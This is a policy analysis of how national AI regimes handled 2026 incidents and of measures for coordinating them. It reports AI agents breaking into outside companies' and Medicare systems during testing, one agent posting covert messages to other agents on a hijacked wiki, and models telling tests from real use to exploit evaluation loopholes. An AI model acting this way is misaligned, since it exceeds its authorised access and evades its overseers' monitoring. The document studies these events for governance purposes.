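Other companies had the same problem. In September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. The safety gap in the testing rules therefore affects developers under both American and Chinese law, including several with good reputations for safety work.

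California's law applied to some of this activity but probably did not require a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Johnston wants broader laws, but the wording of SB 53 is consistent with his claim where nobody was hurt.

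American lawmakers have also proposed a more direct remedy, a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models (OECD, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, 2026). The United States could do this alone and would reach more frontier developers than any other country could, but the bill would not give it the same control over a model that Moonshot was testing in China.

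### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

Several legal experts think the EU AI Act doesn't cover the test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, so Article 2(8) excludes it. Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers to report serious incidents, applies only to models on the market. He sees no clear channel through which a developer must report such a case to the AI Office. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that there is no clear consensus, partly because the Act is product legislation whose central concepts concern placing things on the market.

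The Commission's two answers on whether developers have duties under the Act while testing a model are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which includes testing. But an unnamed Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, and that the Act would become applicable only if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

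A company that sells a model in the EU has to assess the model's risks across its whole life, including the time before the sale. Pistillo's memorandum separates this duty from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the company never sells. The Commission's first answer is therefore convincing for a model that later reaches the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

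This makes the duty depend on a later event. On the day of a test, the developer may not have decided whether to sell the model. If it later cancels the release because of an incident, as a careful company might, it weakens the case that it had to report the incident.

The official's position avoids this problem because it depends on where the damage occurs, not on whether the model is for sale. It would let the AI Office demand a report and repairs. But a duty that begins when a model escapes cannot require the developer to build a secure test environment beforehand. Whether the duty applies also depends on luck, because the same test might affect a company in Brazil and have no effect on the EU market.

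The Commission could find some support in the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that term for planned, temporary trials outside a laboratory and requires participants' consent, so a court would have to stretch the definition to include an accident. Herbosch (2026) takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. No court has decided the point.

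The EU's Code of Practice fills part of the gap for companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if those risks are acceptable. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it has no obligations before release.

The EU could close this gap on its own by amending one article. It could end the exclusion for models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or require any company that sells a model in the EU to report incidents with all its models, including unreleased ones. Küsters cites a precedent in aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. Such an amendment would miss only developers that sell nothing in the EU, and the EU would need help from their home states to reach them.

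A treaty would be neither necessary nor sufficient. The Council of Europe's convention similarly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, except for tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an agent that read patients' medical records, but probably not one that copied a company's test answers.

### Questions from Brussels

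The Commission began asking questions while the legal dispute continued. It says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control and whether such models can still be monitored. Five days after the meeting, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins.

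According to that report, as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin the same day that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models, but she named no companies. Those subjects match the August letters, so Euronews may have been describing those letters rather than a new round.

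The November questions are better documented, because Virkkunen announced them herself. She told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further, specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and requested information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

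The questions do not settle what the AI Office could do about an unreleased model. Its strongest power is to take a model off the market, which has no effect on one that was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggests that regulators spell out which precautions they could require, such as restricting a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

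### How news of an incident reaches a government

The Commission had to ask about the number of incidents. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that her officials receive incident reports but lack an overall picture, and that they had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Her account is strong evidence because an official has little reason to exaggerate her own institution's ignorance.

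Frontier risks do not always escape these regimes. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission learned quickly of these break-ins, which were the best known, but not of less dramatic ones.

One of these concerned RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which OpenAI's agents used in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent researchers uncovered the case and that OpenAI had not formally reported it to the AI Office. The researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information. The Act requires reports only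 of "serious incidents", and it is not very clear how serious an incident must be.

In the spring OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months they wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains why the case fits the reporting rules badly. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had stolen anything from the wiki or shown measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied.

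Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that a named Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had reported it, while Euractiv writes in passing that it had not. The named confirmation is more credible, but the Commission did not say when OpenAI reported the case, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

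OpenAI's classification of the incidents may have affected how fast the news spread. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki as a case of *misalignment*, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in a public post, reported by Euronews (2026), that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It published its own reporting framework in mid-September and can change it at any time.

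OpenAI agents gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least 44 of those days, more than half, passed before OpenAI knew. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery, like New York's, would have made the news public between 7 and 37 days earlier, depending on when in August the company found out. A 15-day deadline like California's would have made no difference if OpenAI had found out in the last few days of the month. No deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the first six weeks, because that would take a law requiring developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents sooner.

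A single state can do some of this. Australia could require any developer that sells there to report every intrusion into an Australian system, wherever the agent was running. But a country without such a rule would still depend on the developer's goodwill, even if another government already had the report. Regulators would need an exchange to pass that report on. An exchange would also help states see patterns, since an incident that looks harmless in one country may be the fifth of its kind.

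Regulators can share only the information they have. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty. The AI Act also does not require those other providers and the companies that build on their models to share incident information with one another. If a weakness in one of these models caused accidents in several products, each company might think its accident was isolated. Regulators in ten countries could then exchange all their reports and still miss the common cause. The EU would have to amend its own law to fix this.

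General laws provide some information that AI laws do not. Data protection or cybersecurity rules may require the victim of a break-in to report it, but the victim often cannot tell that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was.

### Checking what developers declare

Regulators also need to know whether the reports they receive are true. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who campaign for stricter enforcement, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A developer that used 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations but reported 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would appear to fall below the threshold for systemic risk, and the AI Office would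 need records from the data centre, or an informant, to discover otherwise.

California's law has a related weakness, because it holds large developers to documents they wrote themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A developer that writes vague rules for itself is harder to catch breaking them. California could fix this on its own by prescribing minimum safeguards.

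Even an honest declaration can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release safety tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A government laboratory that repeated the developer's tests would have the same problem. Solving it requires better science, which neither a new law nor a treaty can directly supply.

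A state with a large market can require developers to let its regulators examine the models they sell there, as the EU already does on paper, but the number it could examine would depend on how many staff it had. If a model is not for sale, only the country that hosts the developer or its computers can easily send inspectors. Coordination would help by sharing scarce experts among states and letting other states see work done in the host country.

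Badly designed coordination could make verification worse. Suppose the Atlantic regulator in the sketch accepted a developer's false figure, and the Pacific and Southern regulators had agreed to rely on its decision. All three would then be wrong, and the latter two would no longer have a reason to check. Mutual recognition is only worth having if the regulator doing the checking looks at evidence other than the developer's word.

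### Weights that cross borders

A regulator that has verified everything about a closed model can still face a similar model that anyone can download. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model to do more safety testing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the release would be irreversible, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The company chose the delay itself, and a competitor in another country could have decided differently.

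The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that open-weight models catch up with closed models in about three months. If that is right, strict safeguards on a closed model delay public access to a given level of capability by only about that long. The estimate is an average for general capability, so the delay for a particular hazard, such as help with a biological weapon, could be longer or shorter.

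Dangerous open weights are a *weakest-link hazard*, against which the world is only as safe as its least protected jurisdiction or developer. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why one state's efforts achieve so little here. Suppose five jurisdictions have developers that could publish dangerous weights, and each has a 95 percent chance of preventing this in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fails is

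1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent. If one jurisdiction made its own controls perfect, the probability would fall only to about 19 percent. If all five improved from 95 to 99 percent, it would fall to about 5 percent. Real chances are not independent, because developers copy one another's methods, but the advantage of joint improvement would remain.

A state acting alone can reduce the damage. It can fix security weaknesses in the computers of its hospitals and power companies, control purchases of dangerous biological materials, and regulate the services that companies build on open models. These measures also protect against attackers who do not use AI.

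Most open models create no such hazard, and publishing their weights lets independent researchers look for faults that a closed developer might miss. An agreement would need to cover only the few models whose capabilities are dangerous no matter who uses them. It would have to include every country able to produce those models, above all the United States and China, since a pact between the EU and Japan would not cover the most likely sources.

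A treaty's content would matter as much as its membership. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models also apply to models with open weights, so a treaty modelled on them would require a developer to assess the danger before release. A treaty modelled on China's Interim Measures would regulate public services built on the weights, but not the publication of the weights themselves.

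## What keeps the regimes apart and what could bring them together

A joint limit on dangerous open weights would protect every country, but governments that accepted it would lose some freedom to favour their own developers. Governments compete for AI investment and strategic advantage, and companies use that competition to bargain for lighter rules. Some differences between regimes are also worth keeping.

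### The game between many countries

Lancieri and colleagues extend their single-country game to several governments and companies. Each government still decides whether to regulate and how hard to pursue evasion, but must now consider how other governments will respond. Companies can play governments off against each other, and sometimes they *capture* a regulator, so that its rules serve the industry more than the public. The game has four possible outcomes.

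Under *multiple local regimes*, countries regulate at home and tolerate some evasion to avoid conflict or preserve their autonomy. Companies can still operate across borders. Lancieri and colleagues call this "benign fragmentation" and think it can work well when compliance is cheap and economies of scale matter little. But economies of scale matter a lot for frontier models, because a developer needs many customers to recover the cost of one training run. This outcome could give way to another if differences between national rules became too expensive for companies, or if a country suffered serious harm from abroad and its government stopped tolerating evasion.

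*Harmonisation* becomes more likely once governments recognise the problems their differences cause. The game's example is competition law. One country can block a merger between two multinationals, so governments worked through the OECD and the International Competition Network to align their merger reviews more closely. That cooperation has weakened as governments have given more priority to industrial policy and strategic autonomy, and harmonised AI rules could diverge again for the same reasons.

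Under *unilateral imposition*, one powerful jurisdiction regulates early and strictly, and companies follow its rules everywhere because making separate versions would cost more. This lasts only while companies are willing to apply those rules everywhere and no other large country pushes back. It would also weaken if local versions became cheaper to make.

In *full separation*, countries insist on their own AI rules whatever the consequences, and companies build separate products or leave markets. Innovations spread more slowly, and developers lose economies of scale. Governments may accept these losses if they see AI as central to national security or identity. If the losses become too large, aligned countries may harmonise their rules within a bloc while remaining separate from everyone else.

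A fragmented world could have either multiple local regimes or full separation, since neither requires coordination. The sketch of 2030 has elements of both, because the company sells different versions in two blocs and stays out of the third. The word "benign" is also too favorable on safety, because a government in the game regulates to protect its own citizens and has little reason to act when a test in its country endangers people in another.

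### The trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments and companies have to trade the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. Suppose ten countries each have one developer, and every developer sells in all ten. If each government regulates only the developer on its own territory, each developer follows one set of rules, but any of them can move to the country with the lightest rules and supply the other nine from there.

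If each government instead regulates every developer that serves its people, developers can no longer avoid its rules by moving. But each developer must then follow ten sets of rules instead of one, which raises the number of developer-regime pairings from 10 to 100. Each additional pairing could bring repeated tests, another version of the product or a conflicting demand.

Harmonisation would avoid the choice, because a company gains nothing by moving between countries with identical rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect harmonisation mainly within groups of countries with similar interests, and expect high stakes and differing interests to push other countries towards isolation.

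Governments can also end up with both fragmentation and arbitrage. The EU, China and South Korea apply their rules to foreign companies, so they have accepted the drawbacks of fragmentation. Arbitrage is still possible because a developer can relocate activities that the rules' triggers do not cover, such as testing a model it may never sell.

In the forecast of "strategic fragmentation", countries combine independence in computing infrastructure and training data with selective cooperation. Events in November 2026 fit this well. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and three days later the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The topics of the talks fit less well, because the forecast was that countries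 would cooperate where they would gain economically, and these talks were about accidents and military use.

Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies could persuade governments everywhere to adopt equally weak rules. That would end fragmentation without making anyone safer.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for unilateral imposition by the EU. In its *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules outside the EU because they prefer one global product, as Apple did when it switched to USB-C charging worldwide after an EU mandate. In its *de jure* form, other governments copy the EU's law.

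Bradford's conditions for the company form are a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move away, and a product that companies cannot cheaply divide between markets. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied and extended this theory in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that both forms were likely for parts of the proposed AI Act, and that the company form was especially likely for high-risk systems from large American technology companies.

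Their analysis came out before ChatGPT and before the EU had settled its duties for general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed most of its high-risk rules, so companies have had little reason to apply them anywhere, and the most specific part of the forecast remains untested.

Other evidence is less favourable to the forecast. Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It says many governments that might have copied the EU have moved away from binding regulation, looked to other regional bodies, or sought closer relations with the United States or China. Critics also say the EU has too few frontier companies of its own to have a stake in frontier AI. Apple and Meta have delayed products in Europe instead of changing them everywhere, though most of those delays were due to other EU laws.

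Several duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act resemble EU rules. This does not prove that South Korea copied them, and the Act does not include the EU's heavy fines, so it is not a clear counterexample.

Companies probably carry some AI rules across borders more readily than others. A developer can show a label in Paris but not in Chicago, so European labelling rules need not affect American users. Safety tests on a base model are harder to confine to one market. If the developer finds a dangerous weakness and retrains the model, everyone who uses the new weights benefits.

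Most major developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, may already be happening to some extent. Its size is hard to measure because many of these developers had published safety frameworks before the EU could fine them. Even a strong Brussels effect would not close every gap. If the AI Act does not cover a test of an unreleased model in Europe, companies that follow the Act worldwide would leave the same test uncovered everywhere.

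### Why some rules should stay different

Countries disagree about what a chatbot may say on politics and how much privacy people should give up. A single rule would either force one country's answer on the others or be too vague to settle anything. Chatham House sees a risk of vagueness at the United Nations, where members decide by consensus and an agreement can be reduced to what the least willing member will accept. For a harm that stays within one country, such as discrimination in hiring, a national legislature can also take account of local courts, languages and labour law.

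Uncertainty about what works gives governments another reason to keep different rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. If countries act at different times and in different ways, some can try a measure early without committing the others to it.

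A successful experiment can be a *best-shot good*, a benefit that everyone gains once any one jurisdiction produces it and shares it. Suppose five countries try different ways to detect whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and each method has a 20 percent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67

or 67 percent. If all five countries adopted the same method, the probability would be only 20 percent. A joint programme could afford better researchers, but it would need a 67 percent chance of success to match the separate attempts.

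The benefit depends on sharing, because the other four countries gain nothing if the successful one classifies its method. Other countries also need comparable results to learn from a rule. New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports, but comparing them won't show how much the deadline matters if developers meet the shorter one in both states.

Different rules can also keep countries from all making the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including giving it more computing power while it answers. A worldwide treaty with a threshold based only on initial training could miss a dangerous model in every country. Under separate regimes, one country might catch it with a rule based on what the model can do.

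This protection is weaker than the number of regimes suggests, because legislators in different countries can overlook the same problem. European, Chinese and Californian rules differ in many ways, but none clearly required developers to report the break-ins that happened during testing in 2026.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that companies may hesitate to adopt new AI systems when rules diverge, and that the burden on start-ups reduces competition. Bengio and colleagues list lost experimentation as a drawback of coordination and better control of cross-border harms as a benefit.

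States could agree on a minimum for weakest-link hazards, such as the release of dangerous weights, and keep their own rules for everything else.

Some coordination between national AI regimes might not require a treaty. United Nations University points out that a safety protocol from a major laboratory, or an update on the code-sharing site GitHub, can influence development faster than a treaty that takes years to negotiate. Technical standards bodies can also align practice across borders, but if only a few countries and companies take part, the standards may reflect only their priorities.

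### The argument that cooperation needs a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments may build a lasting system of coordination only in a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating.

The argument starts with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Each also fears the other will gain a decisive advantage from more capable AI.

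International institutions are too weak to overcome this, according to Chatham House, and governments know much less about frontier models than the companies do. Their resources are also very unequal. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single training run for future models could cost $100 billion. Governments also increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence of risk.

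These obstacles would hinder some agreements more than others. China's objection would apply directly to a treaty with inspections, but not to an agreement to telephone the other side after an accident, because neither country would have to show anyone its model weights. Agreements on notification could therefore come much earlier than agreements on verification, and perhaps without a crisis.

### Talks between the United States and China

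The break-ins of summer 2026 partly tested whether incidents could bring the regimes together. In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information the countries would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

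US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

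Bessent described a more specific result after the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. One official's account of a conversation is weaker evidence than a signed text, and a promise like this would be very hard to verify. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

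No report up to early December describes the incident channel as running. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consultancy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no federal AI law that requires such reports, so Washington might have nothing to pass on unless a company reported an incident voluntarily.

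The threshold will largely determine how useful the channel is. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, which would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the governments might not have discussed the Hugging Face break-in.

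Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Europe's renewed push

The EU began pressing again for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections in November. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU hopes President Trump's weakened position and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Commissioner Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. No text exists for states to sign, so the talks are about whether to negotiate one.

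The elections may help bring the regimes together less than Brussels hopes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but Bertoldi and Buti's *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (2026) points out that the party lacks the 60 Senate votes that AI legislation would normally need. Trump has also threatened a veto, which would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Friendlier Congress, restless president*, the new Congress has limited interest in foreign policy and limited power to constrain the administration on it. A treaty would be harder still, because the administration would have to negotiate it.

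The midterms could increase fragmentation within the United States. Bertoldi and Buti expect new Democratic governors in Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia to tighten the rules on data centres. Such rules would affect where companies build data centres more than how they test their models.

The EU is also divided over its own rules. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, describes an October debate in which lawmakers broadly supported international cooperation, including with China, but disagreed about how far governments should regulate. The Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for damage caused by AI, but some lawmakers want to revive it. The EU will find it harder to persuade other countries to adopt strict rules while it is withdrawing or postponing some of its own.

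### Canada's proposed board

Canada has proposed an institution instead of a treaty. Prime Minister Mark Carney called in September for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, but it cannot legally compel governments to follow them.

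The Canadian version might do more. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* quotes AI minister Evan Solomon as saying it would evaluate models before their release. He did not say whether it could stop a release. Without that power or access to the models, it would depend on the goodwill of developers and their home governments, as most evaluators do today.

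On 22 September, 20 countries including Canada, Germany and South Africa said that United Nations members should explore creating an institution to set standards and enable verification. Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The 20 countries could still agree to pool experts and compare test results, but they would have little authority over developers in the United States or China.

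On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but did not give a direct answer on whether governments would set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). "We're working with our allies," he said.

### What the response says about the crisis argument

The incidents of 2026 made governments talk more, but about five months after the Hugging Face break-in, none of these efforts had produced a binding arrangement. By comparison, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. They had an international nuclear agency to draft it, and the accident had spread radioactive material across Europe.

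Supporters of the crisis argument can reply that the break-ins were too mild to count as a crisis. They may be right, but if they dismiss every incident that doesn't lead to a treaty as too small, no incident could count against the argument. Either a binding agreement reached without a disaster or a disaster that led to no agreement would be good evidence against it.

Whether a crisis brings the regimes together may depend as much on its cause as on its size. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, whom VOA also interviewed, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. An accident gives both governments a reason to find out what went wrong, while the victim of an attack is more likely to blame a rival and restrict its access to technology. Bessent already describes America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks,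 so a serious attack could easily push the regimes further apart.

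## How a single governance-strength score misreads this world

The talks that followed the break-ins of 2026 may never connect the national regimes, so planners have reason to test policies against a world in which the regimes remain uncoordinated. That is hard to do when scenarios differ only in governance strength. Suppose a health ministry plans to rely on foreign regulators to warn its hospitals about dangerous AI agents. Its planners find that the plan fails in a world of weak AI regulation and works in a world of strong regulation, so they conclude that it is sound as long as other governments regulate AI firmly. In a fragmented world they would be wrong, because a firm regulator abroad could receive an incident report and never pass it on.

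### Three ways to count controls

A small calculation shows how much one score can hide. Let *H* be the set of controls that the world needs, and let *R<sub>j</sub>* be the controls in *H* that jurisdiction *j* enforces. Vertical bars give the number of controls in a set, so a regime that enforces three of four needed controls scores |*R<sub>j</sub>*|/|*H*| = 3/4. Three figures can describe all the jurisdictions together:

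- *mean strength* (*S*), the average of |*R<sub>j</sub>*|/|*H*| across jurisdictions
- the *common floor* (*F*), the share of needed controls that every jurisdiction enforces
- *pooled coverage* (*U*), the share of needed controls that at least one jurisdiction enforces

A governance-strength axis works much like *S*. Planners may never calculate an average, but forming an overall impression from several national laws is similar.

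This invented example has four needed controls and three jurisdictions, A, B and C. All three jurisdictions require release testing, but each omits a different one of the other three controls.

| Control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release testing** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Safeguards during internal testing** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Incident reporting** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Protection of weights** | Yes | Yes | No |

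Every regime enforces three of the four controls, so *S* = 0.75. Release testing is the only control they all enforce, so *F* = 0.25. Each control has at least one jurisdiction that enforces it, so *U* = 1.

If all three jurisdictions instead omit the same control, such as safeguards during internal testing, then *S*, *F* and *U* are all 0.75. Mean strength is the same in this shared-gap world as in the scattered-gap world of the table. Every regime in both worlds enforces three controls, so a planner cannot tell the two worlds apart by studying each regime's strength more carefully, and has to compare which controls the regimes enforce.

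*F* cannot exceed *S*, because every regime enforces at least the controls that all of them share. *S* cannot exceed *U*, because no regime enforces a control that is missing from the pool. The three are equal only if all jurisdictions enforce the same controls.

The distance between *F* and 1 has two parts:

1 − *F* = (1 − *U*) + (*U* − *F*)

The term 1 − *U* is the share of controls that no jurisdiction enforces, and *U* − *F* is the share that only some enforce. In the scattered-gap world, the floor is 0.75 short of 1 entirely because the rules differ, so governments could close the gap by copying one another's laws. In the shared-gap world, the floor is only 0.25 short, but copying would not help because no government has a law covering the missing controls.

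A high mean gives surprisingly little assurance about the floor. On average each jurisdiction omits a share 1 − *S* of the controls, and with *n* jurisdictions the omissions might never coincide. The floor can therefore be as low as

1 − *n*(1 − *S*)

or zero, if that figure is negative. For three jurisdictions and a mean of 0.75 this gives 0.25, so the table already shows the worst case. With ten jurisdictions and a mean of 0.9 it gives zero. If there were ten needed controls and each of ten regimes omitted a different one, a planner would rate the world at 90 percent, and there would be no control that every regime enforced.

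### Which hazards each figure describes

Which of the two worlds is safer depends on the hazard. Economists classify public goods, which benefit everyone once they exist, by how individual contributions combine. In standard theory, the result is the sum of the contributions. Under a weakest-link rule only the smallest contribution counts, and under a best-shot rule only the largest does.

The classic illustration of the weakest-link rule is a low-lying island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. If three sections are 4, 4 and 1 metres high, the average is 3 metres, but a 2-metre wave still floods the island, and raising the 4-metre sections would not prevent it.

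Protecting weights is a weakest-link problem, like the sea wall. In the scattered-gap world, C does not require developers to protect their weights. Thieves who copy a dangerous model from a developer in C can run it against targets in A and B, despite the strict security of developers there. *F* reflects this weakness because it excludes any control that is missing in any jurisdiction. The shared-gap world is safer against this kind of hazard because all three of its jurisdictions protect weights.

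Release testing can be a best-shot good. Suppose a developer sells the same model in all three jurisdictions, and B's regulator finds that the model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. A and C can learn this by reading B's report, and they would learn little more from a second test of equal quality. *U* suits such cases because one jurisdiction's work can be enough for everyone. *U* also shows where governments could find a working example. In the scattered-gap world, A could ask B and C how they supervise internal testing, while in the shared-gap world no regulator has experience of it.

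*U* assumes that B shares its report, though, so it measures only a possible benefit. In a fragmented world, it will overstate how well countries are protected.

For harms that stay within a country, *S* is a reasonable measure, especially if planners weight it by population. A governance-strength axis could work quite well in an exercise about recruitment software or exam marking.

The same distinction affects how willing governments are to contribute. In theory, people should *free-ride*, or rely on the contributions of others, least under a weakest-link rule, because anyone who contributes less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. They should free-ride most under a best-shot rule, because they can enjoy the result of somebody else's effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot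 Models of Public Goods* with participants who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

This is mildly encouraging for protecting model weights, since a government that sees others protecting theirs has a reason to do the same. It is discouraging for research into better safety tests, because every government may wait for another to pay for it. But the experiments are a rough guide to how states behave. A government whose developers profit from light rules may prefer to remain the weakest link. Players who take turns can also see what others have contributed, whereas a government in a fragmented world may not know what its neighbours enforce.

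### Developers that sell abroad

*S*, *F* and *U* describe jurisdictions, but a developer can be subject to several regimes at once. If laws apply to foreign companies, a developer faces every control that at least one of its markets enforces.

In the scattered-gap world, a developer that sells only at home faces three controls. One that sells in both A and B may face all four, because each requires the control that the other omits. In the shared-gap world, a developer faces three controls no matter how many markets it enters.

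Selling abroad therefore exposes developers to more of the needed controls only in the scattered-gap world. Suppose eight of ten developers sell in at least two markets and the other two sell only at home. The ten face an average of 95 percent of the needed controls in the scattered-gap world, compared with 75 percent in the shared-gap world. This is a good argument against relying on *F* alone, particularly for frontier models, because most of their developers need customers in many countries.

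The average is still the wrong measure for a hazard that depends on the weakest link. If one of the two domestic developers is in C, its weights may be badly protected, and thieves need only one copy. Any of the eight international developers that finds the fourth control expensive can also withdraw from the markets that require it and go back to facing three controls.

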